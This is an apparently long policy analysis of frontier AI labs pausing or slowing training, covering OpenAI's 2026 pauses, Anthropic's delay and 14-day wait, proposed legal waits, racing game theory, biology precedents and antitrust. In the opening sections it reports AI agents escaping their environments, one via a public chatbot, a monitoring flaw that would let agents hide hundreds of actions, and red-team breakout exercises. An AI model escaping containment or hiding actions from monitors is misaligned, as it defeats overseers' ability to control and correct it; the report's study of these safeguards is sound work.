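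Two outside researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, worked inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to review its monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring. They examined the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so their findings don't show whether the repairs worked. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact.

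The new defences failed within a month of the big training run restarting. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported on 26 September that an agent had escaped the previous weekend. A configuration error had given a research model limited internet access, and the model used a public chatbot. This time OpenAI paused training, evaluation and all tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It planned to resume once it was confident it had added enough safeguards, a condition only OpenAI could judge.

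OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, so the pause lasted between five and twelve days. It announced the restart on 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the pause OpenAI barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their closed environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before training resumed.

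During that exercise, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression program that much of the web's software relies on. An attacker could send malicious data and run their own code on the receiving computer. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February without realising that it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They have now released updates and published a record of the flaw, so anyone can check this result. It is probably the best public evidence that a training pause in 2026 uncovered something, and it came from attacking the system while normal training was stopped.

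OpenAI judged its August requirements good enough to restart its largest run, but they did not keep a model off the internet in September. The escape doesn't prove that the August work was careless, since the configuration error may have been new. Before a team declares its defences ready and ends a pause, it should try to break them, as OpenAI did in September.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

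Anthropic had its own incidents, which Amodei describes as similar but less severe. Its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, reported that the company had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A training environment is the set of tasks, tools and scoring rules in which a model practises. Pausing only the higher-risk environments lets other training continue, but the company has to know which environments are risky. OpenAI's staff misjudged this in June when they let ExploitGym continue.

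On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as intended). He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic had also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that releases will wait until the company gets better at detecting misuse.

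Amodei says the delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number is the company's own, and a total like this counts minor and serious issues equally. Embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside the company, could eventually check it. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the arrangement, writes on his blog, thezvi, that the laboratories have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised.

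Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research aimed at improving the capabilities of later models. Safety research is exempt. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. Even a short wait prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next one. But the period ends after two weeks regardless of what reviewers have found, unless the company extends it.

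Two weeks is long enough to answer a narrow question. METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, but they already knew what had happened. Reviewers of a new model, however, may not know what to look for, and some patterns appear only after many copies of the model have worked together for weeks.

| Measure | What could continue | What ends it | Evidence for what the company reports |
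|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Smaller runs and evaluations | New security requirements in place | Outside reviewers confirmed earlier weaknesses but not the repairs |
| OpenAI, September | Work without the most capable models, and tests of the defences | The company's confidence in its safeguards | Brotli's developers published the flaw; the rest is OpenAI's word |
| Anthropic, delayed pretraining | Work with existing models | The company's satisfaction with its progress | Anthropic's count of issues fixed |
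| Anthropic, 14-day wait | Safety research with the new model; all research with older ones | The calendar | Too new to have produced any |

### The proposed legal wait

Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait from every frontier developer. He points out that recursive self-improvement covers a wide range of activities. AI models already write code to filter training data and make calculations on chips more efficient. Amodei calls the extreme case "full" recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without any human involvement or understanding, and that successor can build another. He thinks no model can do this yet but one may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to try.

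Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, describes a waiting period during which a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to make future frontier models more capable. The period would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified government agency could lengthen it substantially.

Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. It would keep the loop from accelerating out of control and give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. The comparison is useful but inexact, because a control rod absorbs neutrons so that each splitting atom sets off fewer others, while a waiting period delays each model's help to the next without reducing it. A closer parallel is a reactor's delayed neutrons, the fraction of less than 1 per cent that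 emerge seconds or longer after an atom splits. They slow the chain reaction enough for operators to control it with the rods.

#### How much a wait slows things down

If each model has to wait w days before it can help build the next, a chain of self-improvement can have at most 365/w generations a year. If the model then needs B days to build its successor, the number falls to

365 / (w + B).

| Wait (w) | Building takes no time | Building takes 10 days | Building takes 180 days |
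|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 36.5 a year | 2.0 a year |
| 14 days | 26 a year | 15.2 | 1.9 |
| 60 days | 6 | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| 90 days | 4 | 3.7 | 1.4 |

A 14-day wait slows the chain by only 7 per cent when building takes 180 days, but by 58 per cent when building takes ten days. With the same ten-day building time, a 90-day wait slows the chain by 90 per cent. The rule therefore has little effect while development is slow, and starts to matter when AI has made it fast. This is appropriate for a speed limit, but it also means that a wait adopted early may go untested for a long time.

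A fourteen-day wait would still permit a very fast loop, with up to 26 generations a year. If each generation were 20 per cent better than the last by some measure, 26 generations would multiply that measure by about 114 in a year, while six would triple it and four would double it. Companies could respond to a longer wait by making each generation a bigger improvement.

These figures assume that work on the next model stops during the wait, whereas older models can carry on with it. Suppose a new model could build its successor in 30 days, and the older one works at a fraction r of that speed. During a wait of w days, the older model does r × w days' worth of the work, so the successor arrives after

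30 + (1 − r)w days,

unless the older model finishes the job alone before the wait is over.

| Wait | Older model at half the speed | Older model at a fifth of the speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 days | 30 days |
| 14 days | 37 | 41 |
| 60 days | 60 | 78 |
| 90 days | 60 | 102 |

A 14-day wait may delay development by only a week. If the older model is half as fast as the new one, a 90-day wait achieves no more than a 60-day one, because the successor is ready before the wait ends. A wait delays development most when the new model is far better than the old one, which is also when people most need time to study it. The limits of 26, six and four a year therefore apply to how many times in a row one model can help build the next, and a company could release more models than that.

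Development may already be speeding up. According to Business Standard, METR reported in November that Anthropic's systems were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and named help from AI as one factor. It isn't clear how much of the increase came from AI rather than other causes, such as more computing power.

#### What the law would have to define

A legal wait would have to specify when training ends. Companies save usable versions of a model during training, and could use one to help develop the next model before the waiting period begins. The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" would also allow a series of upgrades that are each too small to count. A limit on total improvement since the last model that completed the wait would prevent this.

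The exemption for safety work is harder to police. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer, but also makes it a better research assistant. Without an exemption, the new model couldn't help researchers study it, and they would learn less during the wait. A company could record each exempt project in advance and let embedded evaluators check whether the results are later used in a more capable model.

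Business Standard points out that there is also no agreed test for whether a model can safely help train its successor. An agency could extend the wait if it found something alarming, but it would not know what result should end the wait. Without such a test, a wait of 60 or 90 days would tend to become a formality.

### Too short, too weak or too powerful

Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build it safely, or how the company would find out if it couldn't. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable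 if every relevant party joined.

Many people who want slower AI progress also avoid the word "pause". An open letter called Pacing the Frontier uses "pacing" instead. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a post on thezvi, Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compares pausing to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine to the car. According to the post, almost everyone signing the letter wants better chatbots, doctors and science, but not superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in 2027. Another commenter there says they have no idea how anyone would measure a speed limit for AI progress.

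The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks 14 days is absurdly short. If Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control after six more generations of models, and nobody makes any progress during the waits, six 14-day waits would delay that point by 84 days. He calls those assumptions optimistic, and they are, since older models can keep working during the waits. On the same assumptions, the legal wait would delay it by 360 to 540 days.

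Amodei believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Fourteen-day waits would take 26 model generations to add up to one year, and 90-day waits would take about four. A 14-day wait is therefore best seen as a test of whether a company can enforce such a rule on its own researchers. Häggström thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should stop unconditionally, even if its rivals don't, so no waiting period would satisfy him.

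Common Dreams (2026) reports that Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI also finds the waits too short and thinks they would let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to go further with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Unlike the companies' pauses, this one would last until the government acted, which could take years. The ban would also need a test for when a system surpasses people, since an AI can already be far better than anyone at one task and poor at another.

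Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, doubt that any rule requiring case-by-case judgments of models can work, because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be. They fear that companies would continue as before, with official approval. This objection applies less to a fixed wait, which doesn't require anyone to judge the model, than to the agency's power to extend the wait, which depends on the agency recognising danger.

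#### Limits on capability

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would rather limit how capable AI becomes than how soon companies can use it. They argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They propose limits on how smart AI may become relative to people, and these limits could rise as safety techniques improve. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards. For the first, it would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model.

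The main measure would be perplexity, which tells how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the words that actually came next probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10. One that gives each a probability of 1 in 5 has a perplexity of 5, so lower is better. Companies can calculate perplexity often and with little compute. But the result depends on the text they use and how the model divides it into pieces, so companies that share a threshold would need to use the same test. A model can also gain dangerous abilities from reinforcement learning or new tools without predicting text any better. Altman and Brockman would use other evaluations alongside perplexity, which helps but makes the threshold more a matter of judgement.

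A threshold stops a developer until it can show that its safeguards work, however long that takes. A calendar wait ends even if the developer hasn't shown this, but nobody can avoid it by doing well on a test. The two could work together, with the wait giving reviewers time to collect the evidence that the threshold requires. Like Amodei, Altman does not favour halting progress. He wrote in September that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress should be slower than it otherwise could be, according to Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that he has also called the capability limits a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

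#### The regulator and the companies' motives

Some critics worry more about who would enforce a wait. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He complains that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects large laboratories with many lawyers to shape the rules and shut out newcomers.

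Regulatory capture is a real danger, but a fixed minimum wait gives officials less power than a licence would, because they can't shorten it for a favoured company. The power to extend the wait is riskier, so a law could require the agency to publish its reasons for an extension and let a court review them. The risk to newcomers depends on how many of them the rule would cover. A wait that applied only to frontier models would exempt most small companies until they reached the frontier.

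Others suspect that the companies would gain from their own proposals. After Anthropic said in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, the blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) called it "pretty convenient" to want rivals to pause while Anthropic had billions of dollars coming in and would keep receiving them during a pause. The proposal could still be right, and Anthropic's delay of its own pretraining hurts Anthropic first, but a rule that slowed everyone equally would help whoever was ahead when it began.

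Charlie Bullock of LawAI likes much of Amodei's essay but would judge Anthropic by its lobbying. According to him, the company has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft that did none of what the essay recommends. Common Dreams reports that the draft would have overridden some state AI laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. As a test, Bullock suggests writing the bill Amodei describes and publicly asking Anthropic whether it supports the bill.

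### Two earlier pauses in biology

Biologists have paused their own research too. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The first kind would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the second would put DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, into bacteria. Berg and his colleagues feared that altered gut bacteria might escape and make people ill.

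Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume. They matched the precautions to the estimated risk of each kind of experiment, and wanted the riskier ones to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. They also agreed to keep postponing a few of the most dangerous experiments.

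The pause lasted about seven months and produced hardly any new evidence about whether the dangers were real. It was useful mainly because it gave people time to agree on how to investigate them safely. The evidence came later, from experiments under the new precautions. In 1979, for example, researchers reported that gut bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse tumour virus almost never infected mice. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had issued strict guidelines in 1976, began to relax them around the same time.

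The US government's pause on gain-of-function research was much longer. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, it stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It also asked researchers who already had funding for such work to stop voluntarily. The pause had no set end date. It initially affected 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted ten of them.

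During the pause, the company Gryphon Scientific wrote a study of more than 1,000 pages on the research's risks and benefits. It mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones, because there was too little data on human error in laboratories to estimate the absolute chance of an outbreak. An advisory board concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight. In December 2017 the government introduced a special review for that share and lifted the pause.

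Officials took more than three years to arrive at a review procedure, and they still lacked the key number. It depended on accident data, which a pause on experiments was never likely to supply but which officials could have collected from laboratories doing less dangerous work. Berg and his colleagues got further in seven months, partly because they had asked for a conference from the start and had postponed only a few clearly described experiments.

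AI companies could copy that part of Asilomar. A 14-day or 90-day wait applies equally to all capability research, even though a new model that filters data poses a different risk from one that designs its successor's training. Researchers could sort such tasks by risk, allow the least risky immediately under monitoring, and delay the rest until they had specific evidence from the less risky ones.

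## Keeping a pause when competitors do not slow down

The biologists who postponed their experiments in 1974 risked little more than another laboratory publishing first, but a company that pauses can lose customers, staff and investors. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that commercial rivals rarely hold back the way scientific rivals can.

### When it pays to go on alone

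Suppose two companies share a market worth £100 million a month. If only one of them pauses, £20 million of its business moves to the other. Each company that does not pause also creates a risk of an accident, and this risk costs each of the two companies an average of £15 million a month because customers blame the whole industry. The table shows what each company earns, in millions of pounds a month.

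| | B pauses | B goes on |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A 50, B 50 | A 15, B 55 |
| A goes on | A 55, B 15 | A 20, B 20 |

A and B would both rather earn £50 million than £20 million. But A earns £5 million more by going on, whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both go on and earn £20 million. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The £5 million is the value of the business a company wins minus its own share of the accident risk it creates. The dilemma therefore depends on customers switching quickly and on other people bearing much of the harm. If courts made any company that didn't pause pay an extra £10 million a month in compensation, it would earn more by pausing, whatever its rival did.

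Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thinks AI companies are already in roughly that position. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he argues that they have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. That incentive works best when customers can see the danger and are the ones harmed by it. Homeland Security Newswire gives the Boeing 737 Max as a counterexample, because Boeing hid the plane's limitations under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

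The dilemma can also disappear if the danger is great enough. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence. Each thinks the chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if it gets there first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes.

Suppose a surviving world is worth 1 to a country if it leads, 0.5 if its rival leads, and 0.75 if they share the lead. If both rush, each has an even chance of being first. The payoff table shows the average result for one country.

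| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Now each country does best by doing what the other does, whether that means holding back or rushing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. The countries need confidence in each other more than they need punishments, and Carlsmith warns that assuming the other side will rush can cause it to rush.

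The result depends on how much each side values a world led by its rival. If a country sees that world as worth nothing, it scores 0.50 by rushing and 0.45 by holding back, even when its rival holds back, so the prisoner's dilemma returns. If the rival's world is worth more than a ninth of the country's own, holding back scores higher when the rival also holds back. A player who doesn't believe in the danger may rush regardless, and Carlsmith accepts that this could make the real situation worse than either game.

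In a comment on thezvi, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving says that companies are not in a prisoner's dilemma, and that one laboratory's decision to stop would make stopping easier for the others. He adds that this depends on how dangerous the situation is, and he thinks the danger is already great enough.

### More rivals and better information

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) models a race among n teams. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of care, s, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The winner avoids disaster with probability equal to its own s. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

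Suppose everyone knows everyone's skill and the leader is Δ ahead of the runner-up. If the leader takes care s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own care to just below s − Δ. That gamble is worth about s − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore gambles if s is greater than Δ/e, so the most care the leader can take without losing its lead is

s = Δ/e,

up to a maximum of 1. A narrow lead leaves little room for care, and so does strong enmity.

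If teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, each chooses a level of care equal to μ/(ne). If each team knows only its own skill, c, it chooses a level of care equal to c/((n − 1)e + 1). The table gives the average chance of disaster when μ and e are both 0.5.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
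| 2 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |

More rivals make disaster more likely here, and so does information about skill, because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to cut corners. However, at this level of enmity, knowing everyone's skill is safer than knowing only one's own. And if enmity is very low and teams know only their own skill, extra teams can slightly reduce the danger, because the best of many teams is more skilled and can take more care.

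OpenAI now publishes how its models' perplexity (how well they predict text) improves over time. It considers the figures competitively sensitive but publishes them because it wants the industry to share a measure of progress. This may help a pause if the measure supports a limit that binds every company. Without such a limit, it mainly shows rivals how close the race is, which in this model makes them less careful.

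OpenAI also complains that it doesn't know whether other laboratories follow comparable safety standards. The model can't be used to predict how information about other teams' care would affect the race, because its teams choose their level of care once and can't respond to each other. Real companies can respond to each other, and their race may have no single winner or finishing line.

### Slower exchanges and petrol pumps

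Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill found that the typical race to trade first on the London Stock Exchange lasted less than a tenth of a millisecond and was worth about £2. Six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of wins and losses. Extrapolating from about two months of data in 2015, the researchers estimated that such races cost investors in shares around $5 billion a year worldwide. Firms compete for this money, so each has a reason to keep buying faster equipment even if all would save money by stopping together.

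Exchanges that slow traders down have stayed small. IEX has handled roughly 2 to 3 per cent of US share trading in most years since it became an exchange in 2016. NYSE American copied IEX's delay in 2017 and dropped it in late 2019, when NYSE American handled well under 1 per cent of trading. In early 2020, the SEC refused to let another exchange, Cboe EDGA, delay some orders by four milliseconds because it had not shown that the design was fair to the traders who would have to wait.

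These shares reflect more than the delay. IEX started without the rebates that larger exchanges pay brokers for sending orders, and new exchanges usually struggle to draw traders away from established ones. IEX has survived for a decade, so a slower exchange can keep some customers who value protection, but IEX hasn't persuaded most of the market to slow down.

Larger exchanges also have a financial reason not to slow down. Budish, Lee and Shim argue in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* that exchanges earn much of their profit by selling fast connections and data. In their model, a slower design could hurt existing exchanges even if traders preferred it, because it would destroy the demand for speed.

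A rule that makes every competitor pause avoids putting any one of them at a disadvantage. Under a rule that took effect in January 2011, Austrian petrol stations could raise prices only once a day, at noon, but could cut them at any time. A station that waited until noon to raise its prices lost nothing to its competitors, because they had to wait too.

*Less Pain at the Pump?* (Dewenter and Heimeshoff, 2012) compared Austria with other European countries and found that its restrictions had lowered fuel prices. It found no such effect from Western Australia's rule that stations must announce the next day's price and keep to it for 24 hours. *Austrian-Style Gasoline Price Regulation* (Obradovits, 2014) reached a less favourable conclusion using a theoretical model with two stations. In the model, the stations set their prices differently over the day and earn the same profit as before, while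 some drivers put up with waiting for a lower price. This shows how companies can obey a delay and still get around its purpose, though it doesn't refute the measured fall in prices.

Germany adopted a similar noon rule in April 2026, after a jump in oil prices. The jump makes it hard to tell how the rule itself affected prices.

The Austrian rule had advantages that an AI pause lacks. Few drivers will cross a border to fill up, and fuel prices are posted on roadside signs, so anyone can catch a station that cheats. The public can't see whether an AI company is using a new model to help build the next one.

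### What happened to the AI companies that slowed

Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. All four came out before Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed its next model, so they can't have been a response to the announcement, but they show that at least one close rival was not waiting.

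OpenAI says that its September pause came at "a real competitive cost", but gives no figure. The claim is plausible, since its most capable models were idle for days while competitors kept working. But OpenAI also had a reason to emphasize the disadvantage of pausing alone, because that is its main argument for the shared standards it was seeking.

Amodei likewise says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. He calls the six-week delay "substantial" because US laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI. If Anthropic leads its nearest rival by three months, six weeks is nearly half of that lead. The actual loss is probably smaller, since UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*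 (2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller research projects continue and make up for some of the delay. But dozens of engineers have left capabilities work for safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are moving, so capabilities work may stay slower after the six weeks end.

Anthropic's shares, which had been trading since 19 November, rose 15.9 per cent to $106.45 on the day the delay was announced. This is one of the few measured results, but it is only one day's price for a newly listed company. Investors may have been reacting to something else, such as the chance that regulation would hold back competitors.

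Commentators disagree about whether pausing would hurt a laboratory's business. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, says that most business customers don't use the newest models anyway, so a laboratory can earn more by selling what it already has than by spending billions on training. Minyang Jiang of the lender Credibly thinks that pulling back would give an advantage to competitors that continue. Neither provides data on what happened to companies that paused.

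The same article's only figure on spending, from the payments company Ramp, is that the top 1 per cent of businesses provide the vast majority of AI companies' business revenue. These heavy users are probably the quickest to switch to a better model, so Mikhailov's point may be true of most customers but not of those who provide most of the revenue.

To measure the effect, researchers would need monthly spending on each company's models before and after its pause. Even that comparison would be difficult, because Google released new models within weeks of OpenAI restarting. For now, the claim that pausing loses a company customers and the claim that it does the company almost no commercial harm both rest on reasoning about incentives.

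### The argument about China

US companies that slow down together might still lose to Chinese ones. President Donald Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown for this reason, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Amodei shares the worry about authoritarian states but thinks the United States has room for reasonable precautions.

The room for a pause depends on the length of the lead. Amodei says the lead is rarely more than six to 12 months, and a six-week delay would use 12 to 23 per cent of a lead that long. But in his September essay, he hoped that slowing down would allow a year or two for work on alignment, which a one-year lead can't provide on its own.

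*Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Diario TI's summary of Amodei's November essay, says he wants domestic rules alongside controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote access to data centres. The restrictions on China buy time only as long as it can't replace the chips it is denied, and they may make it harder to negotiate about anything else.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, draws a different conclusion from the same short lead. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so the United States probably needs a deal with China. The AI Futures Project, where he works, would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. The group would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and would then proceed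 as slowly as possible without losing.

That plan makes good sense in a stag hunt, where China would prefer to hold back if it believed the United States would, but in a prisoner's dilemma China would use the pause to catch up. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries less about this than Amodei does. He thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if the question is whether China would push the frontier much further itself. If Chinese developers mostly follow American ones, an American pause would slow them too. Estimating how many months behind they are isn't enough to tell whether it would, because they could be close behind and still depend on American work.

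### What each remedy needs

Companies and governments have proposed several ways to make a pause last. The table lists them from narrowest to broadest, and each needs more people to agree than the one above it.

| Remedy | What it needs | Who can still go on |
|---|---|---|
| One company pauses | A lead it can afford to spend, or a willingness to fall behind | Every rival |
| Companies agree to pause | A lawful way to agree, and evidence that each has stopped | Any company that stays out |
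| National law | A regulator that can inspect companies and punish them | Developers abroad |
| International agreement | Inspectors whom rival states accept, and quick detection of cheating | Anyone who can hide enough computing power |

#### Setting an example

Amodei thinks good practices spread because companies compete for staff and customers. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates.

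OpenAI matched a competitor's commitment at least once in 2026, when it followed Anthropic in promising to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. But hosting evaluators does little to reduce a company's lead. When Anthropic announced its training delay, OpenAI published a statement about shared standards within hours but did not mention delaying its own next model.

Amodei admits that a company's example has more influence if the company is in the lead, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's race to the top therefore also encourages a race to superintelligence.

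A company can also drop out of the race altogether. Carlsmith points out that it could then put more of its resources into safety research and share the results with everyone. But its rivals would still create the danger it wanted to avoid.

#### Agreements and antitrust law

If companies agree to pause together, none has to fear stopping alone, but the agreement may be illegal. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits for competition against the harm (the "rule of reason"), but they condemn some kinds automatically, including many that limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a joint pause looks a lot like one of these, because competitors agree not to develop or release products.

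He applies the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the others receive a warning.
3. The other developers pause work on similar models.
4. The developer investigates the dangerous capability and reduces the risk.
5. Work resumes once the model meets safety thresholds set in advance.

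If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little antitrust risk. A formal contract between the companies to pause carries the most risk. An option with intermediate risk is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. This is easier to defend than a contract between the companies, but one company's failed test would still force another to pause and reduce its output. Notification duties, verification and penalties make a pause effective, but they are also good evidence of an agreement between competitors.

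Safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward a pause that prevents a catastrophe, but a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general, who can sue regardless of what federal officials think.

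Other specialists see less of a problem. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements which prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition, according to Clubic. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, says that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, has offered to meet any laboratory with a concern.

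They may partly be talking about different things. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that a 2014 policy statement by US regulators supports sharing technical information about cyber threats, but the statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements on how fast to develop models or when to release them. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that existing laws on joint research offer only partial protection. So two companies can probably tell each other about a dangerous flaw with little legal risk, but agreeing not to train before a certain date is much riskier.

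John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the campaign group Public Knowledge, thinks the laboratories described their plans badly and could have emphasised joint work on safety procedures, with slower releases as a side effect. Even then, they would have to avoid agreeing on a maximum level of safety. European carmakers, for example, worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required, which cost them about $1 billion in fines.

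Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

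On thezvi, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond suggests a middle course modelled on section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government approve voluntary agreements between competitors and gives those competitors a defence against antitrust claims. Hammond's version would allow an industry group to share safety practices, pay for outside evaluations and enforce coordinated delays. It would not cover companies that refused to join.

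#### National law

A law deals with both problems. It binds companies that would rather not join, and Felstead notes that a company obeying a legal order to stop is not conspiring with its competitors. Amodei thinks voluntary rules can't be enough, because a single company that ignores them could endanger the public. He wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine.

In the payoff table, a fine of more than £5 million a month would make it unprofitable for a company to continue while the other pauses, if it were certain to be caught. If the regulator catches only one offender in four, the fine has to exceed £20 million. The penalty and the quality of inspection therefore have to be set together. UA.News points out that OpenAI's proposal does not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

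Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation, but less so than about international agreements, because governments exist partly to solve problems of this kind. He would make it illegal for a developer to go ahead until a neutral third party had certified that it met clear safety standards. His main concern is that a country's laws don't bind developers in other countries.

#### Verification between countries

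An international pause needs a way to detect cheating before it pays. In the payoff table, a company that secretly breaks the pause gains £5 million a month until the other company finds out, then loses £30 million a month once both are racing again. Over a two-year agreement, cheating pays only if it stays hidden for almost 21 months. That is encouraging, but it assumes the cheating company can still lose money after it is caught. If a three-month lead is enough to win permanently, inspectors have to find the cheating well within three months.

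Amodei sees evaluators with employee-level access as the key to checking any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Rival governments might not accept such evaluators, since an inspector who can read everything can also pass on secrets. Mowshowitz says that even domestically, laboratories have withheld some access to protect their intellectual property.

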